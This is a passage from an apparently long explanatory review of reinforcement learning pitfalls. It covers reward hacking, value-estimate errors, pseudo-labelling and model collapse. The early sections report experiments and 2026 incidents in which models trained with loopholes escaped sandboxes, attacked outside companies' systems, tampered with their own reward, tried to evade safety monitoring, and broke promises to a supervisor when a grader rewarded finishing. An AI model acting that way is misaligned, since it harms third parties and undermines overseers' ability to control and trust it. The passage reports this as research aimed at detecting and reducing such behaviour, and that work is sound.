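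A single test accounts for much of this. In the first run, the other five tests averaged only 2.4%. The researchers also trained comparison models the same way, but with the loopholes closed. The increase over the comparison model was statistically significant for Olmo 32B. It was less clear for Olmo 7B, because the comparison model had also become slightly more misaligned. The documents alone raised misalignment in two of the four models, before any reinforcement learning.

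When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the instructions from the first version, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, became significantly less misaligned, while the other three became more so. Golechha and colleagues conclude that their training produced reward hacking consistently but emergent misalignment inconsistently. Learning to cheat is evidently not enough to make every model misbehave more widely. Some responses were severe, but the researchers picked these by hand and did not see high rates across all runs.

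### A large model trained on 80 flawed environments

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that more closely resembled the training of a leading model. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew had loopholes. They considered this a plausible stand-in for a normal training run with little effort to prevent reward hacking.

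After the model learned to cheat during training, it left the closed environment it was supposed to work in during simulated security tests and attacked other systems to obtain an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked an outside company's systems even after describing them as real. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The copy of the model saved before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

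Anthropic later reported figures for one of these simulations, which copied parts of a real attack by OpenAI's agents. The task had no honest solution. The model trained to cheat attacked the simulated outside company in 38% of runs (uncertainty range about 26% to 52%). None of the eight ordinary Claude models tested ever attacked it.

The same model appeared well behaved when no grader was apparent or when misbehaving wouldn't have earned a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond the current task. This pattern differs from Betley and colleagues' result, in which models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It looks more like reward-seeking and is harder to detect, because most standard tests of a model's behaviour would miss it.

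### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model's written reasoning can contain hints of reward-seeking. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, a user asked for a random odd number, while stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, so the researchers developed a test that changes those beliefs directly.

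They make two copies of a model and train each on artificial documents, much as Slocum and colleagues did to teach models false facts. For one copy, the documents imply that the grader rewards a certain feature f, such as a particular style of code, while the user or developer prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then compare how often each copy produces f:

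grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't) − (rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't)

The gap is about zero if the model ignores both preferences and 100 percentage points if it always follows the grader. The opposing party is needed because a model that learned only that graders like a certain style might assume that users like it too, or might use the style more often just because it had read about it so much.

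The researchers applied the test to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. On coding style, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. When the documents set the user, the developer and a fictional EU law against each other, with no grader involved, the gaps stayed comparatively small. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

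A second set of tests concerned honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish the task without it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the results:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | When the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
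| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A developer who tested it only in that situation would have concluded that training had improved it.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known tendencies. They trained three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy sided with the party it had learned to please. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. The gap was 86 points in the one based on GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to hack less strongly.

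The o3 result comes from a single training run, and OpenAI didn't release these checkpoints publicly. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but the effect did not appear. The code, training documents and outputs are all public, so others can check this attempt more easily than the original.

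This counts against the idea that RLVR always makes a model a reward-seeker. The o3 result could still be right, because the two models were trained differently. Højmark and colleagues had already found a 33-point gap in an unmodified open model, so the test can detect the tendency outside o3. Olmo models can also learn bad habits from rewards, since Golechha and colleagues' Olmo models readily learned to cheat when their environments had loopholes. Olmo 3's training may have contained fewer situations in which attention to the grader increased the reward. Testing this would require training the same model several times while varying the number of environments and how easy they are to exploit.

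### The security incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR's investigation suggested that their main motive was to learn how the evaluation would score them. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems, also during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet connection, but misconfigured environments had left it open.

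The experiment with 80 flawed environments led a model to start making similar attacks, so reward hacking is a plausible contributor. The researchers tentatively reach the same conclusion. The experiment shows that reward hacking can cause such behaviour, but not that it did in these cases.

Anthropic's own investigation identified two faults. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model read the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When the researchers made that evidence stronger, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

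The researchers found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. It did occur in records of reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training progressed, as it should have if the rewards directly encouraged it. They suspect reward hacking mainly in a different behaviour, attempts to leave a sandbox (the closed environment in which a model is supposed to work). Anthropic tested both this and harmful actions in a simulated hacking exercise, with these results for five of the models:

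| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two behaviours probably have more than one cause, because the models rank differently on each. If a single tendency learned from reward hacking were behind both, we would expect roughly the same order. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox most often but was far less likely than Mythos 5 to do serious harm in the exercise, and Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave but still did serious harm in a third of runs. Mythos 5 also never carried out the simulated attack that the model trained to cheat made in 38% of runs. Anthropic warns against reading the figures too precisely, partly because a model that believes it is in a simulation is correct in these tests.

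The incidents also varied. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A mistaken belief about permission explains much of that incident. All four incidents required an open internet connection.

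### Changing what the reward teaches

The most direct remedy is to remove environments with loopholes from training. Anthropic believes its efforts to do this have helped its newer models, but says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models improve. Developers have therefore looked for ways to stop the remaining cheating from leading to other misbehaviour.

One method is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is permitted, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. Rewarding a model for cheating after it was told not to strengthens disobedience as well as the cheat, and permission reduces this effect because taking the shortcut no longer breaks the instructions. The classroom requests in Betley and colleagues' control probably worked for the same reason. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, a short statement of permission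 reduced misalignment on other tests by 75 to 90%, although the models still cheated nearly all the time in training.

Golechha and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation neatly. Their models should have become most misaligned when the instructions forbade the loopholes, but Olmo 7B averaged about 4% misbehaviour in its worst runs with those instructions, against 10.0% and 12.8% when the instructions didn't mention the loopholes. However, the two versions of the model had been trained differently beforehand, so the comparison isn't a clean test. Inoculation prompting also doesn't remove the cheating itself, and a model allowed to cheat could still learn to pay close attention to its grader.

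*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes another method. A monitor detects cheating, but the developers don't penalise it, because a penalty can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Instead, updates from detected cheating change only a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. Deleting them could also remove types of cheating that the monitor had never caught, presumably because those parameters held what the caught and uncaught types had in common. So far the researchers have tried this only with small models and simple monitors.

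Good traits rewarded in training might spread to other behaviour, as faults can. OpenAI tested this by including a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in a broader mix of tasks. The resulting model did better on more than 80% of over 50 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model given the same amount of training without this addition. It was also harder to steer towards harmful behaviour. Even when the added training covered only one subject, such as health, performance improved in unrelated areas.

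In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own training data. With GPT-OSS-20B, 100 training steps were enough to reproduce the main results, including better behaviour on subjects outside the training data and more resistance to prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker with two newer models. The researchers suggest that their artificial data weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that the models already had less room to improve.

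## Value estimates trained on other estimates

So far, rewards have come from outside the learner: an answer key, a reward model or a monitor. Many reinforcement learning systems also train on their own predictions. A program learning a video game, for example, may estimate how many more points it will score from each position, and correct that estimate using its estimate for the next position. If the later estimate is wrong, the correction is wrong too.

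### Learning from the next estimate

The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99 one step away and about 0.37 a hundred steps away.

An agent could estimate a value by finishing the task many times and averaging the rewards. Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait that long. After a single step from state s to state s′, which earns a reward r, the agent changes its estimate V(s) as follows:

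V(s) ← V(s) + η·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

Here η is the learning rate. The target, r + γ·V(s′), combines one real reward with an estimate of all the later ones. Training towards a target that contains the learner's own estimates is called *bootstrapping*. It lets an agent learn from every step, including those in old or unfinished attempts.

Suppose an agent walks through rooms A, B and C and earns a reward of 1 on leaving C. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct values are 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. If the estimate for C is 2, the updates push B towards 1.8 and A towards 1.62, so C's error of 1 becomes an error of 0.9 in B and 0.81 in A. Each time the agent leaves C, the real reward moves C's estimate back towards 1, and the correction spreads to B and A in the same way.

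In practice, every estimate also has its own errors, for example because a network can't fit all the values exactly. If each step back along the chain adds a new error, the error recursion applies with γ as the amplification factor, so at γ = 0.99 the total can approach 100 times the error added at each step. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives an error of the same order for a chain of one-step updates.

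### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning, a widely used form of TD learning, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. It assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Taking the maximum over all actions a′ available in the next state introduces a bias even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.54 on average. Best-of-n selection picks out a reward model's mistakes in the same way.

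If this bias of 1.54 recurs at every update along a long chain, the total error e satisfies e = γ(e + 1.54), which gives about 152 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. At that discount, no true value can exceed 100 if the agent earns at most 1 per step.

| Number of actions | Bias in one maximum | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.1 | 56 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 13.8 | 152 |
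| 100 | 2.51 | 22.6 | 248 |

These totals assume that the errors are equally large in every state and never average out. But some bias is hard to avoid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that when all m actions in a state are equally good and the errors add up to zero, the highest estimate is still too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the average squared error. With ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is one third.

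If the agent stores a separate estimate for every action and keeps trying them all, Q-learning eventually reaches the correct values, but this can take a very long time. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, tested it on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option of walking away. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, with γ = 0.95, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that fell more slowly reduced this to about $9.60, but the agent would still have preferred any bet to walking away.

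### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and train them on different experience. When the agent updates Q₁, it uses Q₁ to choose the best-looking next action, a*, but takes that action's value from Q₂:

target for Q₁ = r + γ·Q₂(s′, a*)

The roles reverse when the algorithm updates Q₂. If Q₁ overrates an action by chance, Q₂ is unlikely to overrate it too. In the example with ten worthless actions, the average estimate for the chosen action falls from 1.54 to the correct value of 0.

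Double Q-learning can also make estimates too low. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and noise makes the worse action's estimate higher in Q₁ 30% of the time. The value taken from Q₂ then averages 0.7, although the agent could get 1. In the roulette experiment, this underestimation was not significant, and double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver looked for the bias in DQN (deep Q-network), a system that had learned to play many Atari video games from screen pixels. DQN overestimated values in all 49 games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates became extreme, and scores fell as the estimates rose.

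DQN already kept an older copy of its network, the target network, for calculating targets. Double DQN, a modified version, chooses the next action with the current network and takes that action's value from the older copy. This raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. It didn't help in every game, and the score on Centipede fell by half.

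Overestimates can lead to bad play when an agent overrates some actions more than others. If it overrates every action by the same amount, their order stays the same. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its values.

*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) points out that Double DQN only partly removes the bias because its two networks are not independent. Each time the program refreshes the older copy, the two networks are identical for a moment, and the method is then the same as ordinary Q-learning.

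### Estimates that grow without limit

When a system stores a separate value estimate for each state, discounting keeps the total error finite. Large problems have too many states to store an estimate for each, so a network has to calculate all the values from shared parameters. Raising one state's estimate can then also raise the estimate used as its target.

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 1997 how training value estimates on other estimates can go wrong, using an example with only two states and one parameter. State A leads to state B, and B leads back to itself. No step earns any reward, so both true values are 0. The learner estimates each value by multiplying a weight w by a fixed feature, which is 1 for A and 2 for B, so its estimates are w and 2w. Both are correct when w = 0.

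Because both states lead to B, both have the target 0 + γ·2w. The learner looks for the new weight w′ that brings its estimates as close as possible to this target, by minimising

(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)²

Setting the slope to zero gives 5w′ = 6γw, so each round of fitting multiplies the weight by 6γ/5, which is greater than 1 when γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 1.188, so the weight doubles about every four rounds. A weight that starts at 1 reaches 31 after 20 rounds and 983 after 40, even though the learner fits its targets as well as it can in every round.

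Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, discuss this example and the three ingredients behind such divergence:

- **Function approximation:** the states share parameters. If A and B had separate estimates, raising A's value wouldn't raise B's.
- **Bootstrapping:** the targets contain the learner's own estimates. If the learner trained on the total reward it actually received, every target would be 0.
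- **Off-policy data:** the data don't match the behaviour that the learner is evaluating. Here the fit gives A and B equal weight, but an agent moving through these states would spend nearly all its time in B.

Whether the weight grows or shrinks can depend on how much of the data comes from A. At γ = 0.99, the weight grows if A's share exceeds about 4%. If A's share were 1%, each round would multiply the weight by 0.992, and it would shrink toward zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses a version in which A's share is 99%, and by the same calculation the weight would nearly double every round.

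DQN combines all three ingredients and still learned to play Atari games. To find out why, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues ran 336 variants of it on 57 games. The rewards and discount meant no true value could exceed 100. In 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning, some estimates passed 100, often rising above a million, but none grew without limit, and they typically fell back below 100. The same thing happened in the two-state example when the researchers gave the learner a second adjustable number.

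Reducing the amount of bootstrapping made a large difference. An agent can wait for n real rewards before it uses an estimate, which gives the n-step target

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ·V(state after n steps)

With ordinary Q-learning, unrealistic values appeared in 94% of runs with one-step targets and 21% of runs with ten-step targets. Replaying surprising experiences more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77%. Larger networks produced unrealistic values more often but generally played better. Across all the variants, runs with unrealistic values tended to score lower. The runs were fairly short, so the results are better evidence about early training than about final performance.

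### Learning from a fixed dataset

When an agent that can act overrates an action, it tries the action, gets less reward than it expected and lowers its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't correct its estimates this way, because it learns only from records of past behaviour.

Suppose a robot's records show it lifting glasses slowly, which is worth 10. The records contain no fast lifts, but the network estimates that one would be worth 12. Q-learning uses the highest estimate, so 12 becomes part of the target for the previous step. A fast lift would break the glass, but more training on the same records won't correct the estimate. The error in the estimate is called extrapolation error.

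Fujimoto and colleagues (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, proposed keeping the agent close to the data. In their method, batch-constrained Q-learning, a second model learns which actions are likely in the data, and the agent chooses among those. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several methods on Atari games, using data collected by a single policy. The existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and a version of the batch-constrained method did best.

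*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2020) introduced a method that makes the estimates deliberately pessimistic instead. It adds a penalty during training so that the estimates form a lower bound on the true values. An agent is then less likely to choose an action merely because it is unfamiliar, but too much pessimism can make the agent reject good actions. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces this pessimism by using longer stretches of recorded rewards. Its method consistently beat one-step methods on a standard set of offline tests.

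### Whether these errors still limit long tasks

More data should reduce extrapolation error, since fewer actions are then unfamiliar, but it may not reduce errors that build up along a chain of estimates. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this on four difficult simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps for each, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They made sure the data covered the necessary behaviour and gave the agents exact information about their surroundings.

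None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, and performance often levelled off far below 100%. All four failed completely on a task that involved moving eight cubes. Making the networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but wasn't enough to master them.

To isolate the cause, Park and colleagues built an artificial combination lock. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, so the agent has to memorise the whole sequence. They compared one-step and 64-step versions of DQN on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. In the longest lock, information from the end has to pass through about 4,000 updates to reach the start with one-step updates, but only 64 with 64-step updates.

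The one-step version got worse faster as the lock grew. Its errors were larger in states further from the end, as expected if errors accumulate. Yet both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have missed the problem, because the targets were wrong. Larger networks and slower learning rates brought little or no improvement.

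Longer targets also improved results on the robot tasks, often substantially. The researchers' own method, SHARSA, goes further by choosing intermediate goals and learning how to reach each one. Only SHARSA, in either of its two versions, made real progress on all four tasks, although it didn't master them all.

Errors in value estimates explain only part of the difficulty. On the eight-cube task, agents made progress only when they worked through intermediate goals, and this helped even when they imitated the data and learned no values. Learning which action suits a distant goal would therefore be hard even with perfect value estimates.

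The n rewards in a longer target come from the recorded policy's actions, so if that policy acted badly, the target undervalues what a better one could achieve. One response is action chunking, in which the agent estimates the value of a whole sequence of actions, so the recorded rewards come from the actions it is evaluating. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) reports that such a method beat the previous best on the hardest tasks in OGBench, the collection Park and colleagues took their tasks from. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) uses the value of these sequences to keep one-step estimates from drifting, while the agent still chooses one action at a time.

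*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) uses longer stretches of data to check value estimates instead of to set their targets. On average, the best possible value of an action can't be lower than what an agent earned over the next n steps plus the discounted best value from there. The method penalises estimates that violate such limits, and consistently outperformed both one-step and n-step learning in their tests. These papers treat accumulated error as an obstacle, but each also proposes a remedy for it, so the combination-lock experiment is stronger evidence about the cause.

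In *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025), Park doubts that current forms of Q-learning can handle problems with more than roughly 100 meaningful decisions. He observes that most of the major successes of reinforcement learning, including reasoning in language models, have come from methods that learn from fresh attempts by the current policy. GRPO, for example, uses no value estimates, so it avoids the errors that come from training them on other estimates, but it needs a constant supply of new attempts. A language model can produce these easily, whereas Park estimates that a physical robot would need more than several months to generate as many.

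## Training on answers and data made by models

In Q-learning, every target combines the learner's own estimates with at least one real reward. When a model labels its own training data, or a new model trains only on the output of an older one, the targets may contain no outside information.

### A model that labels its own examples

Unlabelled photographs are nearly free, but labelling them costs money, so developers often train a network on a small labelled set, have it guess the labels of other images, and continue training on those guesses, called pseudo-labels. If the network gives its guess a probability of 0.6, the update rule pushes that guess up with a strength of 0.4, whether or not the guess is right.

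Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied the resulting confirmation bias, in which a network fits its own wrong guesses, becomes more certain of them and resists later correction. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels for only 500 or 4,000 images and pseudo-labels for the rest. These were the error rates on held-back images:

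| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels without safeguards | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels in every batch of 100 | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Blended images | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both safeguards | 13.7% | 6.9% |

A network trained only on the true labels had an error rate of 43.6% with 500 of them and 19.3% with 4,000. So pseudo-labels helped when the first guesses were mostly right, and seem to have done harm when many were wrong. (The two sets of figures come from different held-back images, so small differences between them mean little.)

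With 500 true labels, an ordinary batch of 100 images contains only about one image with a true label, so the guessed labels dominate the update. Setting a minimum number of true labels per batch corrects this. Mixup averages two images and their labels in the same proportions, which makes the network less confident in any single guess. Both safeguards reduce the influence of wrong guesses without identifying them.

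### The majority vote as an answer key

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to language models. The model answers each question many times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and answers that match it earn a reward. Because the method needs no human labels, a model can train on the same questions it is supposed to answer.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. In a majority vote among 15 samples, the right answer wins about 79% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the right answer wins the vote about 21% of the time. With 63 samples, these figures become about 95% and 5%. More samples make the result of the vote more consistent, but they make it more accurate only if the model gives the right answer more than half the time.

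Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the vote's mistakes into these two parts. One is bad luck in sampling, when the vote goes against the answer that the model usually gives. For two answers, they show that the probability of this is at most

e^(−2m·g²)

where m is the number of samples and g is the distance between the right answer's probability and one half. With g = 0.1 and 500 samples, the bound is below 0.005%. The other part is a wrong favourite, which no number of samples can correct. In general, a model can't detect this from its own answers either, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

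The update then makes the winning answer more likely. Under the replicator equation, with the same rate of 0.04 as before and 15 samples per vote, a right answer that starts with a probability of 60% reaches 90% after about 50 updates on average, while one that starts at 40% falls to 10% in the same time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the model ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start, if the majority answer never changes and every update makes that answer more likely.

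This process can raise a model's average score without teaching it anything new. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on each of 70 questions and 40% of the time on each of another 30, where its most common answer is wrong. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model now always fails the 30 questions it used to get right 40% of the time.

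When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the mistakes are scattered, as with random label noise. The danger is again a mistake that the model makes consistently, because it can get more votes than the right answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the vote is least reliable on the hardest questions, where a model most needs help.

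### Early gains and later collapse

Training a model on its own answers can at first appear to work as well as training it on correct ones. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by having it answer each question 32 times and treating the most common answer as correct. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy on other contests roughly matched that of a model trained with correct answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, while the model trained with correct answers kept improving.

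After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This solves its training task perfectly, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. In the two-answer example, each question had its own most common answer, and accuracy settled at 70%. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so training can lead it to give one answer to all of them.

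He and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a smaller model. Tuning the training settings changed when the fall came but didn't prevent it, and even with the most stable settings they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps. They also tested rewards based on the model's confidence in what it wrote. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led the model to repeat itself, since repeated words are easy to predict.

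Average scores can hide damage to individual questions long before such a collapse. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed each question through training in three models. The models already solved 44.5% of the questions reliably. They learned to solve only 0.7% that had been beyond them, while their accuracy fell on 21.6%. The balance depended heavily on the model:

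| Model, trained on MATH-500 | Questions that got worse | Questions newly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The Llama model's average score still rose, from 43.9% to 52.1%. The Qwen3 model avoided most of the damage because it already answered nearly three-quarters of the questions reliably, so its votes mostly reinforced right answers.

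When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence, its top answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred.

In their experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more consistently did. In one test with 32 problems, nearly every majority answer was wrong, yet the model still improved on other contests. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour on those problems without shifting its general policy much. The improvement on other contests probably has the same cause as the gains from random rewards, since training can strengthen a useful habit even when it rewards wrong answers.

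This is consistent with the damage that Lin and colleagues found on similarly small sets, because a model can keep its general ability while becoming fixed on wrong answers to particular questions. But test-time training is supposed to help with those questions.

### Keeping a vote honest

A small set of questions with known answers can show when to stop training, and Shafayat and colleagues found that early stopping preserved most of the gain. When no answers are known, one warning sign is the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. Lin and colleagues found that it rises while answers are still competing and then drops as the vote settles. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it dropped.

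Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward while a vote is unstable and gives a small reward to common minority answers. It also skips some updates on questions where one answer has come to dominate after competing with others. Across four tests, the method raised the Llama model's average accuracy from 24.1% to 29.2% and cut the share of questions on which the model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Wang and colleagues instead adjust training to how decisive each vote was, and their method matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons. Both methods limit the effect of doubtful votes, but neither can correct a mistake that the model makes confidently from the start. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about such safeguards, because the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

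Outside checks can correct such mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight in the vote to answers verified with external tools. A program that runs code or checks a formal proof also applies the same standard as the model changes.

A model can sometimes do the checking itself, if checking is much easier than solving. A study by He and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to solve but takes only simple arithmetic to check. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model found wrong answers that they accepted. Their accuracy then recovered, while the model's true performance continued to rise. The method worked with both wordings of the check for a model already trained to follow instructions, but with only one for a model without that training.

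### How a copy of a copy loses variety

When each new model trains on its predecessor's output, errors build up even if nobody selects or rewards anything. In a simple example, the first model is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each later model is a bell curve fitted to 100 samples from the one before it. The fitting method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the mean and variance that make the samples most probable.

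The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. They lie slightly closer to that mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average 1% too small. With n samples per generation, the expected variance after k generations is

(1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With n = 100, this is 37% after 100 generations. Most runs end up below that, because a few with unusually high variance pull up the average, and the median is about 13%. The mean also drifts away from zero. Its expected squared error is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ, so after 100 generations it is typically off by about 0.8 of the original curve's standard deviation.

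Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias in the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays at 1. In most runs, though, the variance still shrinks, and the expected squared error of the mean grows by 0.01 per generation without limit. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, describe this as a random walk, citing a general proof by Xu and colleagues. Each generation adds a random step whose squared size is about 1/n, where n is the number of samples. To keep the total finite, n has to grow faster than the number of generations, which soon requires a great many samples.

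Rare cases disappear first. If 1% of documents concern some unusual subject, a random sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that is trained on such a sample and only copies its frequencies will never write about that subject, and neither will models trained on its output. If the process continues without new data, every kind of document but one eventually disappears, and the chance that a given kind survives equals its original share. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report the same limit for a language model that trains only on its own output. Real models generalise, so they may still produce something absent from the last dataset, but they are less likely to.

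Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this kind of model collapse in work published in 2023 and 2024. In their experiments with language models and simpler generators, common patterns became stronger while rare patterns and overall variety declined. Xie and Hu describe three sources of error: limited samples, models too simple to represent the data, and training procedures that don't find the best fit.

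The way people sample text from models can speed up the loss of variance. Chatbots usually pick likely words more often than the model's own probabilities would dictate, so even a perfect model of human writing would produce too many common phrases. If this cuts the variance by 10% with each generation of models, only about 35% is left after ten generations, however many samples each model trains on.

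Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, try to offset this loss of variance by ignoring words the model predicts with high confidence. The bell curve shows why this can work. The 10% of samples closest to the mean contribute almost nothing to the variance, so leaving them out raises the variance of the rest by a factor of about 1/0.9, just enough to cancel a 10% loss. Leaving out too many makes the variance grow instead. In their tests, models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed.

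### When images turn into copies

In the bell-curve example, collapse is very slow if the dataset is large. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance takes about 690,000 generations to halve. Some researchers have therefore argued that this kind of collapse hardly matters in practice. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) accepts the argument about variance but shows that image generators can fail much sooner in another way.

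One experiment started with 32,768 photographs from CIFAR-10 and trained each new image generator only on the previous one's images. The first generators produced new pictures, but within several generations the later ones were only reproducing images from their training sets. The distance from each generated image to the nearest training image fell almost exponentially across generations. When the experiment started with only 1,024 photographs, even the first generator copied its training images.

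The images still covered much the same range, but they had gathered into many tight clusters, so each dataset contained less information than the last and was easier to memorise. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is lower when the images lie closer together. When a training set had higher entropy, the next generator's images tended to be more original (entropy had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance used to measure originality). Selecting a more varied subset of the available images slowed the decline.

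### Why researchers disagree about mixed data

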